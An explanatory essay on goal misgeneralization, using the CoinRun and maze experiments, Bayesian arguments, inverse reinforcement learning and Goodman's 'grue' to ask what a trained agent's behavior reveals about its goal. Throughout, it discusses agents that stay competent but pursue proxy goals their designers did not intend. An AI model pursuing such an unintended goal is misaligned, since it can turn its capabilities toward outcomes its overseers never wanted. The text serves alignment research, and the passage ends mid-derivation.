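# When intended and proxy goals produce the same training behavior: what can be predicted about a trained agent's goal

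## Intended goals, proxy goals and the CoinRun and maze games

CoinRun is a simple two-dimensional video game that researchers use to train and test artificial agents. The agent starts at the left end of a level, gets past crates, saws and monsters, and collects a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the far right, next to the wall at the end of the level. An agent that has learned to seek the coin and one that has only learned to run right will therefore both run right and collect it.

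Suppose a spectator watches a million successful runs. She learns that the agent can time its jumps, avoid monsters and cope with layouts it has never met. She can predict with some confidence that the next run, on another level of the same kind, will also end at the coin. She cannot tell whether the agent would stop for a coin halfway along, because the coin was at the right end in every run she watched. Her recordings fit both the intended goal and a proxy goal. The *intended goal* is what the designers want the agent to pursue, here the coin. A *proxy goal* is a different goal that calls for the same or nearly the same behavior in training but not in some new situations, here the right end of the level.

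### How the agents learn, and the rules of the games

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. After each action the game returns a number, the *reward*, and the training method adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over a run. The result is a *policy*, a learned rule that maps the agent's observations to actions. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known experiments on the coin problem. Its policies are neural networks that take the pixels of the current screen as input and output a move, with no memory of earlier screens. They are trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), in which the network has two outputs. One, the actor, is the policy, and the other, the critic, estimates how much reward the agent can still expect from its current situation. Training makes the actor more likely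 to choose actions that the critic's estimates favor, but the critic never chooses a move.

A *level* is one generated instance of a game. CoinRun belongs to Procgen, a suite of games that generate new levels on demand so that an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few sequences of moves. Langosco and colleagues normally trained each agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The *training distribution* is the mix of situations that training draws from, and a *distribution shift* is a difference between that mix and the situations the agent meets afterwards. Placing the coin in the middle of the level is a distribution shift, but a new arrangement of crates from the same generator is not.

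The coin pays a reward of 10 and everything else pays 0. Touching the coin ends the run. Training also discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a run that reaches the coin at step $t$ is worth

$$10 \times 0.999^{t}$$

in the game's own units: about 9.0 after 100 steps and about 6.1 after 500. Haste pays a little. But hurrying to the coin and hurrying to the right end are the same thing on these levels, so the discount does nothing to separate the two goals. The ending rule makes matters worse for the spectator. Since the run stops at the coin, she never gets to see what the agent would do next: whether it would carry on to the right with the coin in hand, or turn around for a coin it had missed.

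The maze game, also from Procgen, has a mouse and a piece of cheese. The game builds each maze with Kruskal's algorithm, which connects all the cells without loops, so there is only one route between any two cells without backtracking. In the original game, the cheese is placed at random. Langosco and colleagues changed the training levels so that it is always in the upper right corner. The shortest path is therefore the same whether the mouse is heading for the cheese or the corner.

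One constant creates the ambiguity in each game, though it was introduced differently. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) confirm in *Goal Misgeneralization* that CoinRun places the coin at the right end by default. To distinguish the two goals, the experimenters had to change the test levels. In the maze, they changed the training levels and could use the original game as the test. The objection that the researchers planted the ambiguity is therefore fair for the maze but weaker for CoinRun, where the ambiguity came with Procgen, a suite designed to produce robust generalization. Procgen varies a great deal from level to level, but it doesn't vary the coin's horizontal position.

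There may also be more than two candidate goals. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent that ends up at the right of every CoinRun level might be heading for the tall wall there rather than simply moving right. In training, moving right leads to both the coin and the wall. Any other constant feature of the end of a level could also be the agent's goal.

### Wrong goal, lost skill or wrong reward

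If the coin is moved, the agent may still go and get it, as the designers wanted. If the agent does not get the coin, it matters why.

An agent that fails after a shift from its training conditions may have lost its skill, so that it no longer acts competently toward any goal. This is *capability failure*. In the conference slides for their paper, Langosco and colleagues illustrate it by changing the contrast of the image that the CoinRun agent receives. Shah and colleagues give a similar case from a three-dimensional world in which an agent has to visit colored spheres in the right order. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent.

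In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent stays competent after a distribution shift but pursues a goal other than the intended one. For example, a CoinRun agent may avoid every saw and monster but run past the coin to the far wall.

The score alone cannot separate these cases, because an agent that dies on the first saw earns 0, and so does an agent that runs the course flawlessly but passes the coin. Somebody has to look at what the agent did. The distinction matters because the dangers differ. Langosco and colleagues argue that an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, whereas a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its capabilities to bring about arbitrarily bad states. Neither failure is dangerous in CoinRun, but the game is useful because the two are easy to tell apart by eye.

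A wrongly written reward is a different fault. Suppose the designers of CoinRun had rewarded the agent for every step to the right. An agent that ran past a misplaced coin would then be doing exactly what it was rewarded for, and the fault would lie in the reward. Researchers call this *reward misspecification*, or *specification gaming* when the agent exploits the flaw. Langosco and colleagues distinguish it from goal misgeneralization by how the model scores on its training reward. A model that exploits a misspecified reward behaves badly but still scores highly on that reward, while a model with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly. In the two games the reward is correct, because the agent receives it only for reaching the coin or the cheese.

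The choice of levels is arguably part of the specification too, so designers who never moved the coin did not fully say what they wanted. Shah and colleagues describe the feedback in such cases as underspecified rather than incorrect, meaning that several goals fit it equally well on the training data. A separate name for these cases is still useful because it helps designers look for the problem in the training levels rather than in the CoinRun reward, which contains no error.

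Langosco and colleagues list two prerequisites for goal misgeneralization. First, training must be varied enough to produce skills that still work after the distribution shift; otherwise the result will be capability failure. Second, some proxy must correlate with the intended goal during training and diverge from it afterwards. They say both conditions are easy to meet, but an agent trained under them may still learn the intended goal. Which goal it learns depends on the *inductive bias* of the network and the training method, which is their tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well.

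### What "goal" means here

The *pursued goal* is the goal that best describes what the agent competently does. This is a weaker sense of "goal" than the ordinary one, because it doesn't depend on how the network represents the goal, or whether it represents it at all. It can therefore apply to a small network with no memory. The CoinRun policy might be just a bundle of reflexes such as "press right, and jump when a saw is close". If those reflexes reliably get the agent to the right end across thousands of unfamiliar layouts, then "it pursues the right end" is a good description, and it is useful because it predicts where the agent will go on the next layout.

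Shah and colleagues explicitly take this approach, inspired by the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the practice of treating a system as if it had goals. They define a model's behavior as consistent with a goal in some setting if the behavior can be viewed as performing that task well there. Several goals can fit this definition at once. In CoinRun's training levels, both "reach the coin" and "reach the right end" fit, so the question of which is *the* goal has no single answer based on those levels alone.

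The spectator's question still has an answer. Once training has ended, the network's weights are fixed, and together with the rules of the game they determine how the agent will act when the coin is moved, apart from any randomness in how it picks its moves. She doesn't know how the network responds to inputs she hasn't seen it receive, and the answer need not involve a hidden desire.

Langosco and colleagues give the idea a mathematical form, borrowed from earlier work by Laurent Orseau and others on telling "agents" from "devices". Take a recorded run, or trajectory, $\tau$. One way to explain it is that something was pursuing a reward function $R$; the other is that some fixed rule $d$, with no goal behind it, produced the moves. Averaging over all candidates of each sort, weighted by how plausible they were beforehand, gives two probabilities:

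$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

The weights $\eta$ are the prior plausibilities. A common choice for $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)$ makes a run's probability grow exponentially with the amount of reward $R$ it collects. A policy then undergoes goal misgeneralization if, in the new environment, its reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average. Bayes' rule then ranks the candidate goals by $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R \mid \tau) \propto p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$, but a run that is equally likely under two goals doesn't change their relative plausibility.

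The definition is neat but hard to use. The paper acknowledges that a useful prior over goals is difficult to write down and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. It carries out the calculation in a small grid world. For CoinRun and the maze, it instead proposes goals that fit the agents' observed behavior, which is reasonable but relies more on judgment than the formula suggests.

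Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must also be *capable* of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would bring out the skill much faster than training from scratch. This matters for borderline cases, such as a CoinRun agent that never learned to tell a coin from the scenery. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, this agent misgeneralizes its goal if it runs competently past the coin. Under the stricter definition, we would first need to find out how quickly it could learn to fetch coins. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional.

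### Origin of the idea and of the name

This worry predates the experiments. Langosco and colleagues trace public discussion of it back at least to 2016, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two early writers on AI risk, wrote about it. The usual analogy was to evolution, which selected humans for genetic fitness, yet humans mostly care about food and love rather than the number of their descendants. In 2018 Christiano distinguished "benign" failures, in which a system performs badly when it meets something new, from "malign" ones, in which it stays competent but works toward a goal nobody intended. He acknowledged that the line between them is not always clear.

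In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues developed a fuller theory of the problem for models that search for good actions, guided by an objective of their own. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger distinguished two tasks that follow from this. Outer alignment means matching the training objective to what people want, and inner alignment means matching the model's actual objective to the training objective. The coin problem is one of inner alignment, though it need not involve a search. Langosco and colleagues state that their experiments do not demonstrate a model with an inner search process, and that an agent can misgeneralize its goal without one.

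Hubinger proposed a maze experiment later in 2019. An agent would train on small mazes with a green arrow at the end, then face a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. It might get lost, find the end, or navigate skillfully to the arrow. In his version, the end of the maze was the intended goal and the arrow was the proxy. The cheese experiment reverses the roles of place and object, which is possible because the designers decide which goal is intended. Hubinger also saw a risk that the experiment would prove something trivial. If researchers build two rewards to be identical in training, it is unsurprising when the agent follows the wrong one, so he wanted an environment in which the ambiguity looked natural.

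Langosco, Koch and their collaborators, brought together by a research program called AI Safety Camp, took up the maze idea and added CoinRun. They released a first version of their paper in 2021 and published it in 2022, describing it as the first empirical demonstration of the phenomenon. In the first version, they called the phenomenon "objective robustness failure". Rohin Shah suggested "goal misgeneralization", which they adopted to avoid confusion with reward misspecification and to keep the field from having two names for the same thing. Another 2022 paper, by Shah, Varma and others, extended the term beyond reinforcement learning to any learning system.

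## Why identical training behavior cannot decide between two goals

The spectator watching CoinRun cannot tell from a million recordings whether the agent seeks the coin or runs right. If its premises hold, the argument below gives her little reason to expect that more recordings, or closer study of the ones she has, would settle the question. Let $R$ be the intended goal and $R'$ the proxy goal. Let $E$ be the training levels and $E'$ the new levels that the agent will meet later.

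1. On $E$, the best policies for $R$ and for $R'$ coincide.
2. On at least some levels in $E'$, they differ.
3. An agent's goal affects its moves only by determining which moves are best.
4. From 1 and 3: any record of play on $E$ is equally likely whether the agent pursues $R$ or $R'$.
5. A record changes the relative probability of two hypotheses only if it is likelier under one of them than under the other.
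6. From 4 and 5: a record from $E$ leaves the relative probability of $R$ and $R'$ where it was, however long the record is. Given 2, what the agent will do on $E'$ stays open to the same degree.

In CoinRun and the modified maze, premises 1 and 2 follow from where the coin and the cheese are. Premise 5 follows from probability theory. Premise 3 is the doubtful one, because it implies that even an agent's mistakes are unrelated to its goal.

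Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, a paper that shares the game's name, define goal misgeneralization in the same notation. Write $\pi$ for the agent's policy and $\pi^{R}$ for a policy that maximizes $R$. The agent misgeneralizes if there is some $R'$ for which

$$\pi|_{E} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{E} \approx \pi^{R}|_{E}, \qquad \pi|_{E'} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{E'} \not\approx \pi^{R}|_{E'}$$

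The spectator's recordings are evidence about only the first half of this definition, and that half is equally true of an agent that has learned to seek the coin.

### The argument in numbers

Bayes' rule, written for two rival hypotheses and a record $D$, is

$$\frac{P(R \mid D)}{P(R' \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid R)}{P(D \mid R')} \times \frac{P(R)}{P(R')}$$

The fraction on the far right is the prior odds, or how plausible the coin-seeker was compared with the right-runner before anyone watched a run. The middle fraction is the likelihood ratio, the only term that depends on the record.

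The probabilities in this example are made up. Suppose the spectator starts with even odds between the coin and right-end hypotheses, and that on a typical training level either kind of agent has a 0.3 chance of making exactly the moves she recorded. After 1,000 levels, the likelihood of her record is $0.3^{1000}$ under both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is 1, so her odds are still even. If she had started at 4 to 1 in favor of the coin, perhaps because she trusts the designers, her odds would still be 4 to 1. The argument shows that the record leaves her starting odds unchanged, not that the two goals are equally probable.

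Suppose someone puts the coin halfway along a level and the agent misses it. A coin-seeker might miss it with probability 0.05, perhaps because it died on the way. An agent that runs right might miss it with probability 0.45, since it often bumps into the coin by accident. The likelihood ratio is 0.45 to 0.05, so even odds become 9 to 1 in favor of running right. The spectator who began at 4 to 1 for the coin ends at 9 to 4 for running right.

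The invented figure of 0.55 for the right-runner is close to a measured one. Armstrong and colleagues scripted an agent that only moved right, jumping or ducking at random, and it still got the coin 55.50 percent of the time on levels with randomly placed coins. Because an agent can often catch the coin just by moving right, a catch is weaker evidence than a miss. With the numbers above, a catch has probability 0.95 for the coin-seeker and 0.55 for the right-runner, so it shifts the odds by a factor of only about 1.7. Four catches in a row would support the coin hypothesis about as strongly as one miss supports its rival.

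### Equal rewards, equal best policies, equal behavior

People who say that two goals are "the same in training" may mean any of these, and the argument needs a particular one.

Two goals have equal rewards if their rewards match at every step that can occur on the training levels. Armstrong and colleagues point out that this is true in CoinRun, where reaching the right end is the same as getting the coin. If the designers run the training program once with a reward for the coin and once with a reward for the right end, using the same random seed, every calculation will be the same, and so will the finished network. "Trained to get the coin" and "trained to reach the right end" then describe the same training run and differ only in what the designers had in mind. Learning which reward the designers wrote into the program therefore doesn't help an observer predict the agent's goal, and the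 training method can't distinguish the two goals either.

Equal best policies are a weaker condition than equal rewards. Consider a maze where the cheese lies on the only route to the corner and the run continues after the mouse has eaten. The two goals reward the mouse at different squares, but a mouse that takes the fastest route to the corner also gets the cheese as fast as possible. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call such a level *non-distinguishing* because every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. In a *distinguishing* level, some policy that is best for the proxy goal is not best for the intended goal. A non-distinguishing level provides no training signal to correct an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly.

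This definition runs in one direction only, which is enough for a question about training but slightly too weak for the spectator's question. In her maze, a mouse that wants only the cheese may wander anywhere after eating it, while a mouse that wants the corner will keep going. If the mouse turns around after the cheese, she has evidence that it does not want the corner, even though the level is non-distinguishing. The record is useless to her only if the best policies for the cheese are also best for the corner. CoinRun meets this stricter condition because the run stops at the coin.

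Finally, equal behavior is a property of particular recordings. Two agents whose best policies differ can leave identical recordings if the spectator watches only a stretch where their routes overlap. Recordings can also differ when the agents' best policies are the same, because real agents don't play perfectly, and this could undermine premise 3.

### What mistakes can give away

Whether an agent's errors carry information about its goal depends on where the errors come from. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use a simple model of an imperfect agent. In each situation some set $A^*$ of moves is best for the agent's goal. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the agent picks one of these at random, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it picks one of the others at random:

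$$P(a) = \begin{cases} (1-\varepsilon)/|A^*| & \text{if } a \text{ is in } A^* \\ \varepsilon/|\text{other moves}| & \text{if it is not} \end{cases}$$

An observer doesn't know $\varepsilon$, so they average over all its values from 0 to 1. The result depends only on how many best and how many inferior moves the agent made, and on how many of each it had to choose from. A goal can be the better explanation even when the path is inefficient. In one of the paper's examples, this holds for a system that takes 66 steps to reach a blue balloon it could have reached in 36.

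Under this model, mistakes don't help distinguish two goals that have the same best moves in every situation, because each mistake lowers both likelihoods by the same factor. A mistake can distinguish the goals if it leads to a situation where their best moves differ. Suppose the coin stood two steps short of the end wall. The fastest route to the wall would still run through the coin, but an agent that jumped too far would land between the coin and the wall, where a coin-seeker would turn back and a right-runner would not. In the standard game the coin sits right next to the wall, so there is hardly any room to land between them.

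The exponential model from the previous section, in which runs that collect more reward are more likely, leads to a different conclusion. Getting the coin and covering ground to the right, with points for each new stretch, both call for much the same full-speed run. But an agent that dies on the last saw has collected nothing toward the first goal and almost everything toward the second. If the agent's goal is to cover ground, its deaths should therefore bunch toward the end of the level. If its goal is the coin, the model gives no reason for them to bunch there, since the agent collects nothing wherever it dies. An observer could therefore look for evidence of the goal by recording where the agent dies over many runs.

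A real network is unlikely to follow either formula exactly. Its errors come from whatever it failed to learn, and they might differ depending on its goal. For example, a coin-seeker might hesitate when a crate half hides the coin, while a right-runner might jump over the coin, hit the wall and drop onto it a moment later. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be easier to learn than the intended goal when they rely on simpler features or give reward more often. If so, two agents that behave identically after training may have behaved differently early in training. Experiments on training history would be needed to show whether that difference is useful.

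Even a tiny leak would let the spectator decide between the two goals if she could interpret it. If each training level favored the coin hypothesis by just 1 percent, the factors would multiply over 1,000 levels to $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000 to 1. But if the levels carry no information and her assumptions about how coin-seekers err are off by 1 percent per level, she will reach the same odds without any evidence. To interpret leaks safely, she would need to know how agents with each goal err, probably from watching agents whose goals someone has already established by other means. Premise 3 therefore holds approximately, and the exceptions are hard to exploit from the recordings alone.

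### The same tie in inverse reinforcement learning

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward that would explain observed behavior, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds a policy for a given reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced the problem, noted that infinitely many rewards may fit a given policy in a fixed environment. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two reasons for this, only one of which is a concern in the coin example.

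*Representational unidentifiability* is a matter of units. Take an environment with four states that pay 1, 2, 3 and 4. Subtract 1 from each and divide by 3, and they pay 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh prove that no environment built on those states can bring out a difference between the two, because adding a constant to every state or multiplying by a positive number never changes which policies are best. (In a game that can end, the agent has to go on collecting the constant after the end. Otherwise a coin-seeker with a small income per step would gain by putting off the coin.)

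They also include an agent that values every state equally. It has no reason to prefer any move, so any behavior is consistent with its reward, including a perfect run to the coin. No experiment can refute this hypothesis outright, but we can ask how probable the observed behavior would be under it. An indifferent agent that picked its moves at random would have almost no chance of clearing a million CoinRun levels.

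*Experimental unidentifiability* arises when two rewards lead to different behavior in some environment, but not in the one the observer is watching. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a grid with walls always takes a shortest path to a square called x. Its routes fit x being the only square with a reward, but they also fit another square, y, having a smaller reward, with the agent passing through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. To distinguish these possibilities, the experimenters move the walls. In one new layout, the agent's route shows that it values y. In another, the agent prefers y if x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

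Two rewards that differ only in units never satisfy premise 2, because they lead to the same behavior on every new level. An agent that values the coin at 10 will go to the same places as one that values it at 1, so it doesn't matter which of them training produced. The goals of reaching the coin and reaching the right end, like x and y, can lead to different behavior on a new level. Langosco and colleagues name experimental unidentifiability as one way goal misgeneralization can arise.

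Amin and Singh also show how much changing the environment can help identify an agent's reward. Suppose the experimenter can decide where every action leads. She first has the agent choose between pairs of states to find the best and the worst. Then, for each remaining state, she offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. With $d$ states and a tolerated error of $\epsilon$, the number of experiments grows only as $\log(d/\epsilon)$. They also tried a more realistic setting, a 10-by-10 maze in which the experimenter can only rearrange walls and the highest reward is 10. With observations from a single maze, the estimated reward for at least one square was off by more than 5, even in the best set-up they found.

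These results assume that the agent behaves optimally in whatever environment the experimenter chooses, which may not be true of a trained network. A CoinRun agent placed in an unfamiliar level may get stuck, which would reveal little about its goal. Still, the results show that the ambiguity comes from observing the agent in only one kind of environment. The ambiguity is harmless when the aim is to mimic good behavior in the environments at hand. A follow-up, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), observes that most earlier work aimed for this rather than for generalization to new tasks.

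### Recognizing a goal-directed agent without knowing its goal

The agents-and-devices formula takes a recorded run and returns a probability for each candidate goal. These probabilities can make it nearly certain that some goal lies behind the run while still leaving open which goal it is.

In tests by Orseau and colleagues, the method classified a system that ran in circles as a "device", because a short list of reactions covered everything it did, and a system that headed straight for a balloon as an "agent". Langosco and colleagues applied the method to a 20-by-20 grid world. Their candidate goals were all the accessible squares, each treated as a fixed destination, plus the actual goal wherever it was. Their devices reacted only to the kind of square in front of them. The figures below are negative log probabilities, so a lower number means a better explanation.

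| Type of run | As agent | As device | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its training position, run goes there | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, run goes to the old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, run goes to the new position | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| New starting point, run wanders at random unless it meets a memorized path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

The run in the second row is the misgeneralizing one. With natural logarithms, the gap between 14.1 and 30 means that the run is about eight million times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. The well-behaved run in the third row is also attributed to an agent, with the same near-certainty. Both results are right, since both runs go purposefully somewhere, but a designer therefore cannot use the last column to tell whether the agent is going to the right place.

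The first row shows the spectator's situation, with the goal where it was in training. An agent would therefore make the same move at every step whether it was following "go to that square" or "go to the goal, wherever it is". The formula gives both candidates the same likelihood, and Langosco and colleagues gave all candidates the same prior, so the two are equally probable. An observer can therefore be 99.99 percent sure that she is watching an agent and still consider either goal equally likely.

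In an example from Orseau and colleagues, this split appears and then disappears during a single run. A system in a grid with four balloons heads toward one of them, then changes course. Its whole path is far more probable as an agent's than as a device's, with scores of 30.3 and 64.5. But for much of the path, the calculation rules out one balloon without favoring any of the others. It identifies the green balloon as the goal only after the system enters a corridor where the routes diverge.

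Langosco and colleagues scripted the runs in the table to imitate each kind of success or failure, so the table is a check on the formula and contains no new evidence about trained networks. The verdict "agent" also depends on how limited the devices are. If the list of devices had included rules that respond to the exact row and column, "walk to the top right" would have qualified as a reaction, and the gap would have shrunk. Neither point affects the tie in the first row, which occurs because the goals have the same best moves.

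### Goodman's "grue" and the charge of proving too much

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described a similar tie in lectures he gave in 1953. A thing is *grue* if someone examines it before some future time $t$ and it is green, or if nobody examines it before $t$ and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains, a gemologist who has examined only green emeralds has exactly as much evidence for "all emeralds are grue" as for "all emeralds are green". But the two hypotheses predict different colors for an emerald first examined after $t$.

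"Coin" and "right end" are related in the same way as "green" and "grue", with the change of levels in place of the date. This invites an objection. We are justified in expecting the next emerald to be green, even after $t$. If a tie in the evidence prevented the spectator from drawing conclusions about the coin, it would also prevent gemologists from drawing conclusions about emeralds, and physicists from drawing conclusions about anything. The argument would then rule out all learning from experience, so it must contain a mistake.

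The six steps above show that a reason to prefer one goal over the other cannot come from the record, so it has to come from the prior. They don't address whether some priors are better than others. The objection would therefore succeed only against a stronger claim, that nobody can have good reason to prefer one goal, which the steps don't establish. The spectator uses such a preference all the time. For example, she rightly ignores the goal "reach the coin on training levels, and the left end on all other levels", even though it fits her million recordings perfectly.

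An example with two emeralds shows how the prior determines what we learn from an observation. Suppose "both green" and "both blue" each have prior probability 1/3, and the two mixed orders each have 1/6. If the first emerald is green, the probability that the second is green rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If instead the mixed orders each have prior probability 1/3 and the uniform ones 1/6, the same observation lowers that probability to 1/3. Both calculations apply Bayes' rule correctly. Since the second half of the twentieth century, many Bayesians have held that the rule solves the problem of induction. *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume’s Problem* (de Canson, 2025) names Colin Howson's 2000 book as the classic defense of this view. In Howson's words, Bayesianism supplies "the logic of consistent reasoning". But consistency is all it gives a spectator, so two people who reason consistently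 from different priors will watch the same million runs and still disagree as much as before about what the agent will do when the coin is in mid-level.

Goodman's own answer was that people project some words into the future and not others because of the words' history. "Green" has been used in many past predictions and "grue" in none, so "green" is better *entrenched* and overrides its rival. He wrote in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1983) that "Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere," which is the difficulty for any simpler account.

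Entrenchment doesn't help with CoinRun, because "coin" and "right" are both ordinary words that people have long used in predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that a hypothesis is *nonprojectible* if it conflicts with another hypothesis, both are supported by past cases, have no counterexamples and can still be tested, and neither overrides the other. The two goals fit this definition exactly. A deeper problem is that Goodman was describing how people choose between hypotheses, whereas the question here is which rule a network learned, and the network didn't learn from the history of English. How simple or contrived a goal sounds in English may therefore not match how easy it is to compute from pixels.

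The spectator can also run a test now, by moving the coin in the game's code, whereas the gemologist must wait until $t$ to examine a post-$t$ emerald. And researchers can repeat the process that produces trained agents, which they can't do with the laws of nature. Training many agents under the same conditions and counting how many seek the coin would let them base the prior on observed frequencies. Whether the inductive bias of networks is regular enough for this is an empirical question that the symmetry argument does not settle.

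### Which predictions the tie leaves open

Sober, in *No Model, No Inference*, divides Goodman's riddle into a question about generalizations ("all emeralds are green" or "all are grue"?) and a question about the next emerald. The division is useful for CoinRun, because the spectator can often predict the next run without knowing the goal. Let $p$ be her probability, after watching, that the agent seeks the coin. Her probability for any event $A$ in the next run is

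$$P(A \mid D) = p \, P(A \mid R) + (1-p) \, P(A \mid R')$$

in which $P(A \mid R)$ and $P(A \mid R')$ are her estimates for a coin-seeker and a right-runner with the skill she has observed. Let $A$ be "the agent survives the next ordinary level", and say the estimate is 0.98 for both. Then $p$ drops out, and the prediction is 0.98 whatever she believes about goals. The symmetry argument doesn't touch it. Further recordings improve it, since they show her how often this particular agent dies.

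Let $A$ instead be "the agent misses a coin placed halfway along". With the made-up numbers from before, the prediction is $0.05p + 0.45(1-p)$, which lies between 0.05 and 0.45 and equals 0.25 if $p$ is one half. Observing the agent on more ordinary levels will not change $p$, though it might refine the two endpoints a little by giving more evidence of the agent's skill at staying alive.

Further levels are "ordinary" in this sense if both goals have the same best moves in them, however different the levels look. New backgrounds, new monsters and longer courses would make the recordings more varied, and the spectator would learn a good deal about the agent's skill from them, but nothing about its goal as long as the coin stays at the right end. If even a few of the recorded levels have the coin elsewhere, the proxy is no longer perfect and premise 1 fails for those levels. The spectator should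 then watch those recordings and skip the others.

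## What behavior still allows one to predict about a competent agent

If the spectator somehow learned that the CoinRun agent wants the coin, she could make a good guess about what it will do when the coin lies halfway along the level. She couldn't be certain, because its choice also depends on what it expects to happen when it reaches the coin. For example, an agent that wants the coin but expects any coin away from the wall to kill it will jump over this one and run on.

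*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies the version of this problem in which an observer knows the agent's goal but not its beliefs. It proves that the observer can use the agent's behavior in training to rule out some of its choices in a later situation, though mostly when that situation was common in training.

### What the theorems assume

The agent has a *utility*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well things went and that the observer can see in the record. The agent always takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to its own *causal model*, a set of rules for how each quantity in its world depends on the others and on hidden factors. As with the pursued goal, this description only has to fit what the agent does, and nobody has to find such a model inside the network.

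The agent is also *grounded*, meaning its model gives the correct probabilities for the outcomes of each possible decision in the training environment. Grounding does not extend to an *intervention*, in which someone sets a quantity to a fixed value, overriding whatever normally determines it. Two grounded agents can therefore expect different results from the same intervention.

This observer has far better data than the spectator. She knows the exact probability of every outcome after every decision, as if she had an unlimited record. That includes decisions a fully trained agent would hardly ever make, so Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent explored before it settled on a course of action. She learns nothing more from the agent's own choices, because anyone who knows the goal and these probabilities can work out what a grounded agent will choose in training. She lacks only the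 agent's expectations under the intervention.

An agent is *weakly predictable* in a new situation if an observer can rule out at least one decision without knowing which of the causal models that fit the record the agent has. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. If there are only two possible decisions, the two definitions are equivalent.

### Two causal models that fit the same patients

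In the paper's running example, an AI system chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. The outcome is 1 if the patient does well and 0 if the patient does badly. Blood pressure, $Z$, is either 0 or 1. Patients fall into five equally common types, but the record doesn't show each patient's type. The system will now treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes $Z$ at 1.

The table gives two causal models the system might have. Each pair of numbers shows the outcome under treatment 0, then under treatment 1.

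| Patient type | $Z$ in training | Outcomes in training, both models | Model A, $Z$ fixed at 1 | Model B, $Z$ fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

In training, treatment 1 succeeds with 60 percent of all patients, and treatment 0 with 40 percent. Among patients whose $Z$ is already 1, treatment 1 always succeeds, while treatment 0 succeeds half the time. For patients on the second drug, a system with model A will choose treatment 1, as one would expect from these results, but a system with model B will choose treatment 0.

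The models can disagree because no patient of type 2, 3 or 5 had a $Z$ of 1 in training. Those who did were all of types 1 and 4, and they may differ in other ways from patients whose blood pressure a drug has changed. The models differ in how they treat the missing cases, and we cannot tell from the record which one the system has.

The observer can still calculate how far the expected utilities might differ. Types 1 and 4 make up 0.4 of the patients, and their outcomes are settled. The outcomes of the other 0.6 are open. Treatment 1 has its lowest possible expected utility, 0.4, if all the patients whose outcomes are open do badly on it. Treatment 0 has its highest, $0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8$, if they all do well on it. The advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 is therefore at least $0.4 - 0.8 = -0.4$. The same calculation with the treatments swapped gives $0.2 - 1.0 = -0.8$ as the lowest possible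 advantage of treatment 0.

She can exclude a treatment only if the other one's lowest possible advantage is above zero. This is true of neither treatment, so she can't exclude either. She also can't raise the lower bound of -0.4, because model B reaches it exactly. The range for treatment 1's advantage, from -0.4 to 0.8, is mostly positive, but that doesn't make treatment 1 the more probable choice, because the calculation shows which models are possible without assigning them probabilities.

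### Why common situations are easier to predict

The paper's first theorem generalizes this calculation to interventions that set quantities to fixed values. The observer can rule out a decision if and only if its best case is worse than the worst case of some other decision. The best and worst cases range over every possibility that training left open.

The rule becomes simple when the agent learns nothing else about the patient and its decision doesn't affect the quantity in question. Let $p$ be the share of training situations in which that quantity already had its new value. Let $a$ and $b$ be the average utilities of the two decisions in those situations. The observer can rule out the decision with average $b$ if

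$$p\,a - \big(p\,b + 1 - p\big) > 0, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad a - b > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

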